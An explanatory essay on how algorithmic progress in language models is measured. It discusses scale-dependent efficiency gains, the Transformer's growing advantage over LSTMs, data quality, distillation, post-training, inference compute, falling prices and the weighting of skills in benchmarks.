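In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new types of language model side by side at several sizes. Most new techniques saved little compute. The largest saving came from replacing one type of network with another, and it grew with the size of the run. This contradicts the assumption of parallel curves behind the yearly rates of 3× and 6×.

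### When two curves are parallel

For a well-tuned method, loss falls with training compute roughly as

loss = E + K × C^(−α)

C is the training compute and E is again the error that remains at any size. K sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Let an older method have the constants K_old and α_old, and a newer one K_new and α_new. Suppose the newer method trains with C FLOP. The older one needs G times as much to reach the same loss, where G is the compute efficiency gain. E cancels, which leaves

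K_old × (G × C)^(−α_old) = K_new × C^(−α_new)

and therefore

G = (K_old / K_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so G is the same for every run and the two lines are parallel on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the exponents differ, G depends on C, and the change in method is a scale-dependent innovation. For example, if the new exponent is 1.5 times the old one, G grows with the square root of C, so a method with a gain of 5 at 10^20 FLOP has a gain of 50 at 10^22 and 500 at 10^24. If the new exponent is smaller than the old one, G shrinks as C grows and eventually drops below 1.

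The derivation assumes that both methods have the same E. If the older method levels off at a higher loss, no amount of compute will let it match the newer method's best runs, so the gain has no finite value for those runs.

### Most components save little

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

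| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which each unit applies to its input | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment during training | Inverse square root or linear decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05× |
| Place of normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
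| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.87× |

The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older choices for the first four components and older normalisation. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Gains multiply when each is measured between one complete method and the next at the same capability, but not necessarily when each comes from replacing a single part of a finished model.

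Gundlach and colleagues trained the retro and modern Transformers at eight sizes and found that the two curves had nearly the same slope. The gain from AdamW also changed little with size. They did not test every component separately across sizes, but the combined result suggests that no component becomes much more valuable in larger runs.

Some techniques are hard to test on tiny models, so estimates of their gains come from earlier studies. The estimates are about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 6.3× gain of the modern Transformer over the type of network it replaced gives about 60×, compared with the 22,000× implied by the 2024 estimate from published models.

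### The Transformer's growing advantage

Before 2017, the standard network for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It processes a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a Transformer relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and put the same effort into tuning the learning rate for both.

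The Transformer's curve was steeper. Epoch AI gives its advantage as 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3×10^16. In the formula above, G is proportional to a power of C, and these two points determine that power:

ln(26 / 6.3) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP. Compute is 10^8 times larger at 10^23 FLOP, so the gain there is about 6.3 × (10^8)^0.42, or 14,000×. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.094 for the Transformer, which would make the LSTM's about 0.066. This small difference in exponents is enough to produce the increase.

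Their own total, which also includes the twofold gain from mixture of experts, is 21,400× at 2×10^23 FLOP, the size they give for the largest runs of 2025. The breakdown follows, alongside the figures for the smaller runs of 2023.

| Source of the gain over an LSTM | At 1.3×10^22 FLOP (2023) | At 2×10^23 FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 725× | 846× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | Nearly 10× |
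| Other tested components and mixture of experts | 2.6× | About 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

Chinchilla rebalancing changes how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well near the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but under the older rule the part of the loss caused by too little data falls too slowly, and the waste increases as runs grow. The gain from rebalancing therefore also depends on scale, although it is not a simple change of exponent.

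The move to Transformers and the rebalancing account for 91% of the total gain in 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The values in the first row of the table grow slowly because its Transformer still follows the older rule, a limitation that the rebalancing removes.

### One series of models, several yearly rates

If a gain depends on compute, its yearly growth depends on how fast compute grows and on the reference method. For example, a developer might train the same kind of Transformer every year, changing only the compute, which grows 4.2-fold a year. The gain would then grow by a factor of 4.2^0.42, or about 80%, each year if measured against the LSTM, but would stay at 1 if measured against the developer's own Transformer recipe.

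Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for modern Transformers with mixture of experts. They get an improvement of 63% a year relative to the LSTM but zero relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they assume that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain over it. That zero may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. One finds a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, the other 20× at only 10^20. The estimates differ, but if the gain does grow with compute, these models also improve relative to an ordinary Transformer, and scale-dependent innovations explain even more of the total.

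Because the gain depends on the size of the training run, some of the growth in the 2024 observational estimate, which covers models from 2012 onwards, may reflect the Transformer's widening lead over earlier networks. Gundlach and colleagues counted innovations that explain 6,930× (2.23× a year) of the 22,000× gain between 2012 and 2023. They suggest that data selection, better tokenisation and a long tail of smaller improvements may explain the remaining factor of about three. However, the 22,000× figure is itself uncertain, so coming within a factor of three of it is only weak confirmation.

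### Extrapolating from tiny models

Epoch AI's main objection is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer runs used about 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the 10^23 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues draw their conclusions. The gap is larger for the LSTM, whose runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If a Transformer at 10^23 FLOP has a 14,000× gain, an LSTM would need more than 10^27 FLOP to match it, over ten orders of magnitude more than any LSTM run in the study. Even the 26× gain at 3×10^16 FLOP probably depends on a fitted line, because the matching LSTM would need about 8×10^17 FLOP.

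Small errors in the gains grow quickly when the power law is extrapolated this far. If the second gain were 20× instead of 26×, the power law would give about 3,300× at 10^23 FLOP instead of 14,000×. Errors of this size are realistic, since a later version of the paper changes the gain at the smaller size from 6.3× to 7.9×.

The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When they turned off dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising the training data, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

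For training runs of the size used in 2017, they extrapolate a gain of 91× from LSTM to Transformer, which roughly agrees with other estimates. The 2024 paper attributes a gain of 60× to the change, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP. The growing advantage is therefore fairly credible up to the size of the 2017 runs, but the figure of 21,400× is much less credible.

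Gundlach and colleagues also did not compare datasets, because each dataset has its own scale of loss. A better dataset could itself change the slope. Their experiments leave out post-training too, including the training of reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimated to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

### Gains that shrink or reverse

Some innovations lose value as models grow. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP adjust whole matrices of parameters together, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that their gain over AdamW was at most 1.4×, for a model with 130 million parameters, and fell to 1.1× for one with 1.2 billion. A researcher who tested them only on small models would overestimate their gain on larger ones.

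That decline may come from the tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that these optimisers keep their advantage if researchers correctly adjust settings such as the learning rate as the model gets wider and deeper. If the settings suit only the small model, a constant gain will appear to shrink as the model grows. The same problem could make the LSTM's curve look too flat.

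The length of training matters as well. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), Muon needed 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens than AdamW at most training lengths, a fairly constant gain. Another optimiser, ADANA, did worse than Muon in short runs but caught up in longer ones, so researchers who tried it only in short runs would have rejected it.

Data filtering shows a clearer reversal. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared about 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Models of different sizes were trained on each version, repeating the data as often as useful. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Filtering avoids wasting a small model's training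 on poor text, but it also removes information that a large model could have used.

Mohri and colleagues then varied the amount of text and predicted that, with a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, the unfiltered version might become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. Forethought puts the largest current runs at about 10^26, so developers still have good reason to filter. However, the best level of strictness is already changing. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the share of documents worth keeping grows with compute C, as C^0.14 in one collection and C^0.25 in another. With ten times more compute, a developer should therefore keep about 1.4 or 1.8 times as much of the collection.

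*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had found a similar reversal in models that connect images with text. Keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best in a short run, but a run twenty times as long repeated the same examples too often, and looser filters did better. A filter's compute efficiency gain therefore depends on the length of the run, and a gain measured at one length may not hold at another.

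### Reinforcement learning and performance ceilings

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how different training recipes improve with compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They described each recipe by an S-shaped curve:

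R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of validation problems that the model solves, and R_0 is its value at the start. A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is.

A change that only lowers C_mid gives a constant gain. If B changes, the gain varies with a power of compute, for the same reason as it does between two loss curves with different exponents. If the ceiling, A, changes, the gain may have no finite value. Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. By their fit, the less precise version would never solve 55% of the problems with any amount of compute, so the gain at that score is not finite.

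Most of the changes Khatri and colleagues tested affected B and left the ceiling about where it was, but the type of loss function and the batch size could shift the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better with little compute fell behind in longer runs, so the ranking of two methods could depend on when the researchers stopped training. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so not every increase in B counts as software efficiency. For example, PipelineRL raised B mainly by reducing the time chips sat idle.

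Khatri and colleagues tested their curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The prediction was close, but a doubling of compute is a short extrapolation. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a plateau usually appears only late in training, after the point where most RL runs stop, and a formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, also fits the observed range. The exact ceilings are therefore uncertain. Even without a ceiling, the gain would still depend on scale, because the gap between two recipes widens as compute grows if they gain different amounts from each doubling.

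The size of the model that enters RL matters too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a much larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Someone who counted only RL compute could mistake the benefit of a larger pre-trained model for a sixfold improvement in RL methods. Forethought thinks RL for reasoning is probably scale-dependent, partly because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. But it says no one has measured a clean relationship between compute and gain.

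### How much compute discoveries need

Researchers can discover an innovation in small training runs even if it works best in large ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer improves efficiency by a factor of hundreds or thousands at 2×10^23 FLOP, which is 5,000 times as much compute as those experiments used.

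Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training compute. These include faster ways to do the same calculation, which save time on a chip without raising software efficiency. Among the innovations that do raise software efficiency, the share possible under those limits may therefore be lower than half.

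Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). That is faster than the price of computation fell, so researchers also spent more. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will use about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. New ideas may not require this much, since researchers with large budgets may run larger experiments than they need to.

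The published experiments also leave out much of the compute used to develop these innovations. Barnett could not count failed attempts, or later studies that checked whether an idea still worked in larger models. Leaving out the later studies matters most for scale-dependent innovations, because a small trial shows only a small part of their value. His count also treats every innovation as equally important, although Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes produced most of the gain. Barnett therefore provides good evidence that small experiments can produce useful ideas, but much weaker evidence about how much total progress would continue if compute were limited.

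### Larger runs without new ideas

Measured software efficiency can rise even in a year without new discoveries, if a developer applies an existing scale-dependent method in a larger training run and compares the result with a sufficiently old reference method. A forecaster who treats this increase as research output credits researchers with a gain that came from a larger budget. The same mistake affects estimates of how much a given amount of research effort raises efficiency.

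Holding compute fixed suggests how large the effect might be. Using Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2017 to 2025, Forethought estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Gundlach and colleagues mention only 20× at that size, but the power law through their two measured gains gives about 110×, closer to Forethought's number. Almost all of this smaller gain still comes from the Transformer, so the years after 2017 would have contributed little.

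Scale dependence cannot explain all of the measured progress. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute, yet the estimated gain between them is 30× to 3,000×. In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, the changes made after the early Transformer give a combined gain of about 25× at 2×10^23 FLOP. Unless the true gain between the two models is close to 30×, much of it must come from factors their experiments left out, such as data and post-training. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely reason.

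If developers stopped increasing compute, efficiency might improve more slowly than in the past, because existing methods would no longer gain value from larger runs. Forethought points out that the opposite is also possible. Some innovations that would have shown no benefit in earlier, smaller runs may be worthwhile in today's much larger ones. Researchers could then keep finding such innovations at constant compute, and the results from smaller runs might be a poor guide to their number and value.

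## What the number mixes together: data, post-training, inference and different skills

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers left out data and post-training, which probably produced much of the gain between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Estimates from published models include some of both but cannot separate them. They also mostly don't account for how much computation a model uses to answer a question, and they average over skills that improve at very different rates.

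### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI notes, however, that the two networks do not look that different. The text that developers train on has changed much more.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explain a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. According to Millidge, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3 have practically the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, which happened to include some mathematics and code. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models), including mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions like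 those in benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

He also points to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data written or labelled by people. Each took in around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell most of it came from large AI developers. Some of the money now pays for reinforcement learning environments, such as replicas of shopping websites in which a model practises tasks.

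None of this measures a gain in efficiency. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and reading more tokens takes more training compute, so part of its lead comes from compute rather than software. Developers' spending on data shows that they think it is worth buying, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge calls his own case "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing it properly by training an old and a new architecture, each on old and new data, with the same compute.

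Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han ran such a test and published it as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public dataset. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A trained classifier selected the latest, UltraFineWeb, from a far larger crawl of the web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss is not comparable across datasets, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

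| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | About 15× | 1.57× |

If the gains from data and recipes were independent, the last row would show 12.0 × 3.7, or 44×. They overlap, much as the separate improvements to the Transformer did, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between them. If both gains are measured from the 2019 combination, crediting data with its full 12× leaves 1.25× for the recipes, and crediting the recipes with their full 3.7× leaves about 4× for data. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the total gain is then between half and nine tenths.

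Patel and Han warn against applying this result to large models. Careful data selection helps small models most, as Mohri and colleagues also found. Many changes to model recipes keep very large runs from failing, and a run of 10^19 FLOP would not show their value. The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a later dataset with patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests little of that material.

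The figure for data may also be too low, because Patel and Han compared different selections from the public web and did not test synthetic data or text commissioned from experts, which Millidge considers very important. Their experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than model recipes in small pre-training runs, but it does not show the proportions in the largest runs.

In the 2024 equation for language models, most of the estimated gain came from using tokens, rather than parameters, more efficiently. This seems to offer independent support, but Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on that paper, considers it weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. A better algorithm can also get more out of the same token.

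Ho is also not convinced that data is enough to explain the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, including the capabilities-index estimate of 6× a year. These studies are evidence against distillation as the main explanation, but much weaker evidence against data in general. A model trained without distillation or synthetic data can still have been trained on well-filtered text and thousands of problems written by specialists.

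### Distillation and the teacher's compute

An early example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small "student" model that learned from a larger "teacher", Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

Call BERT's training compute 100 units, so that DistilBERT's is 3. The compute efficiency gain then depends on what one counts:

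- The student alone took 3 units, so the gain is 100 ÷ 3, or about 33×.
- The student and its teacher together took 103 units, so the gain is 100 ÷ 103, or 0.97×, which is a small loss.
- If ten students share one teacher, each accounts for 3 + 10 = 13 units, and the gain is 7.7×.

In general, with teacher compute T, student compute S and n students, the gain over the teacher's method is T ÷ (S + T/n). In this example, it approaches 33× as n grows. All three answers are slightly too high, because BERT's own method would have needed fewer than 100 units to reach 97% of BERT's performance.

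A company that already owns the teacher can reasonably use the 33× figure, but a newcomer who would have to train both models saves nothing. Studies of published models nearly always count only the student's compute. For example, the fiftyfold fall in compute that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and distilling it. Their figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

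The usual estimate counts only the training run, so it also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, even when nobody calls the process distillation. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, it uses about 2×10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on that text then takes about 6×10^22 FLOP. Generating the data therefore takes over three times as much compute as the training run.

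Distillation helps catch-up progress much more than frontier progress because the teacher model has to exist first. A developer whose largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP can distill much of the resulting model's capability into a model that takes far less compute. But using another 10^25 FLOP to train a student of the same teacher will not, by distillation alone, produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

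The boundary is slightly blurred. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a leading model of its time, from GPT-4.5. A model can also learn from its own output if something separates the good answers from the bad. In one technique, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and the developer trains the model on those that work. Running the solutions adds new information, so this kind of synthetic data can improve even the most advanced models.

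### Post-training

That programming technique is one of fourteen examples that Davidson, Denain and colleagues examined in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). To compare improvements reported on unrelated tests, they converted each one into a compute efficiency gain on a single benchmark, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Its efficiency gain on those tests was therefore more than 20×.

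| Technique | Gain and where it appeared | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20×; facts, mathematics, dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) | Over 9×; many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26×; one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
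| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900×; following instructions | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI summarises the gains in the survey as usually 5× to 30× for a single technique. These numbers date from the GPT-3 era, and Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers without running experiments. Many are lower bounds. They cannot be combined into a total, because the techniques overlap and often help in only one area. InstructGPT, for example, showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

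Reasoning models brought a more general improvement. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) applied the same conversion to OpenAI's o1 (2024). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by that of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9× on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave values between 1× and 100×, with about 10× in the middle. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute of the models they examined.

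The 10× figure combines better training with longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without "extended thinking", which is long reasoning before the answer. Without it, the model showed about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of roughly 3. This split slightly overstates the contribution of training, because even without extended thinking the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

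Other parts of the calculation are guesses. Ho and Berg also included o3, which OpenAI may have built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning. The fitted curve also runs through successive GPT models, so it understates the gain for the same reason as in the comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. There is good evidence of a large gain on mathematics and science, but 10× is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

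#### Why nobody has a good yearly rate

Researchers cannot derive a growth rate from a tenfold gain from one innovation. They would need a series of models with known post-training compute, which developers rarely publish. The only yearly figure Epoch AI found is 3×, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

The gap also distorts estimates for training as a whole. Suppose an old and a new model each used 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, and the new one used another 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The new model performs as well as the old method would have with 5×10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knows only the pre-training figures calculates a gain of 5×. But the new model used 2×10^25 FLOP in total, so the gain is 2.5×. If developers increase post-training compute every year, outsiders will mistake some of that increase for better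 software.

Developers have also moved a good deal of compute into post-training, which is poorly documented. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

Researchers disagree about whether estimates should include gains from reasoning training. In the discussion under Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suggested that the result might be too high, partly because later models were more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher asked why that was a problem. Reasoning training should count when estimating how little compute a developer needs to reach a given score, but it distorts an estimate of how fast pre-training improves.

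### Trading training compute for inference compute

Inference compute is the compute a model uses each time it answers. A developer can often reach the same capability with less training compute by letting the model use more inference compute, so the training compute needed for a given capability varies. The usual definition of software efficiency counts only training compute. It therefore leaves out the extra compute used by chain of thought, which raises the compute per answer about tenfold.

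Consider two models with the same score. Model A took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 10^14 FLOP per answer. Model B took 10^24 FLOP to train but reasons at length, using 10^16 FLOP per answer. Judged by training compute, B's method is ten times as efficient. After n answers, the total compute is

A: 10^25 + n × 10^14
B: 10^24 + n × 10^16

The totals are equal at about 900 million answers. Epoch AI put the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at close to a billion, so if each asked a single question, B would have used more compute than A. For a researcher who needs a thousand answers, B uses far less compute. We can't say which model represents better software without knowing n.

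Developers also make the opposite trade, training fairly small models on much more text than would be best for the training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run. According to Patel and Han, frontier models exceed the training-optimal amount of data by up to 100 times. Such a model looks inefficient when models are compared by training compute, even though its developer may have saved money overall.

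In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how much recent progress came from spending more on answers. They measured how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the regression with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast when cost was held fixed. Spending mattered much less on a mathematics test modelled on the AIME competition and on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming skills without directly making answers more expensive.

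The result is a correlation, and the programming estimate comes from only 21 data points. Still, it means that a score is hard to interpret without its cost. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when o3 attempted the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. A fair comparison of two training methods would hold inference compute per task constant, or report the training compute needed at several levels of inference compute.

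Developers can also use a gain in effective compute in different ways. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, describes one possibility in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post it calls speculative. Redwood guesses that once AI systems match top human experts, each further tenfold increase could allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals, like going from 200th best to 10th. Another developer might use the whole gain to run more copies, so two companies with equal effective compute could end up with very different systems.

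### Why falling prices measure something else

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies have to publish them. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen unevenly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. That 750-fold reduction works out to roughly 80-fold a year, far above the average. On the mathematics benchmark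 FrontierMath, costs barely moved for a long stretch, then dropped steeply in mid-2026.

Tom's Hardware also reports that the cost of a given level of performance fell by 66% a quarter at first, but by 32% two years later. This is a slowdown from about 75× a year to under 5×. Costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which developers can prepare for more easily, so some of the decline probably reflects tuning to the benchmarks.

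Prices can also fall because competition shrinks the seller's margin or because chips get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They first found that the price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, reasoning that competition leaves little room for a markup, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation.

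This 3× is similar to the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but it describes the cost of answering a question, not of training a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, likewise argues that the agreement between three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months is misleading because they measure different things. It attributes falling inference costs mostly to distillation, which developers use to turn each new frontier model into a cheaper "mini" version. If that is right, prices mainly track catch-up progress.

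Either measure can easily change without the other. Suppose a developer halves a model's parameters (N), doubles its training tokens (D) and gets the same score. Training compute, 6 × N × D, has not changed, and neither has software efficiency by the usual definition. But each answer now takes half as much computation, so the price can fall by half. Conversely, if a better training method makes a model more capable at the same size, the price per token may stay the same.

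The hardware correction is also uncertain. Inference depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, as well as on its operations per second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Correcting for operations alone would have wrongly credited the remaining factor of about 1.8 to software. *The Price of Progress* covers an earlier period, so it is unclear whether its correction has an error of that size.

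Prices also fall at different rates for different levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. But the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Averaging over skills

A new training method can improve efficiency more for some skills than for others. Suppose a developer using it needs only a hundredth of the compute to match the old method at coding, a 100× gain, but half the compute to match it at writing, a 2× gain, so no single figure describes both gains.

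One answer is to combine the two skills in an index. Let coding have the weight w and writing the weight 1 − w, and assume that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to either skill. The new method then raises the index by as much as this increase in compute would:

G = 100^w × 2^(1 − w)

| Weight of coding | Single gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0× |
| 20% | 4.4× |
| 50% | 14× |
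| 80% | 46× |
| 90% | 68× |

Every row describes the same method. Other reasonable rules give other answers. If one model has to match the old one in both skills, the gain is only 2×, because writing determines how much compute it needs. If the developer trains a separate model for each skill, and each used to take 100 units, the total falls from 200 units to 1 + 50 = 51, a gain of 3.9×.

The weights can also change unintentionally. If evaluators add coding benchmarks until the weight of coding rises from 20% to 80%, the measured gain grows from 4.4× to 46×, even though the method is the same. A forecaster could mistake this for an acceleration in research.

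Equal weights don't always give skills equal influence either. If coding scores rise three times as fast with compute as writing scores do, an index that weights each skill at 50% effectively gives coding a weight of 75%, and the gain is 38×. Skills do respond differently in practice. Redwood Research compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for people. It thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. It measured the improvement in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely human scores spread. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a college admissions test, but 1.4 higher on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

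The 100× and 2× figures are invented, but reasoning training also improved some skills much more than others. With a large budget for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the AIME-style mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond, according to Ho and Berg. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and text editing between GPT-4o and an early version of o1, so the gain there was close to 1×. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. They think reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and such tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. An average over benchmarks may therefore overstate the gain across all uses of the models.

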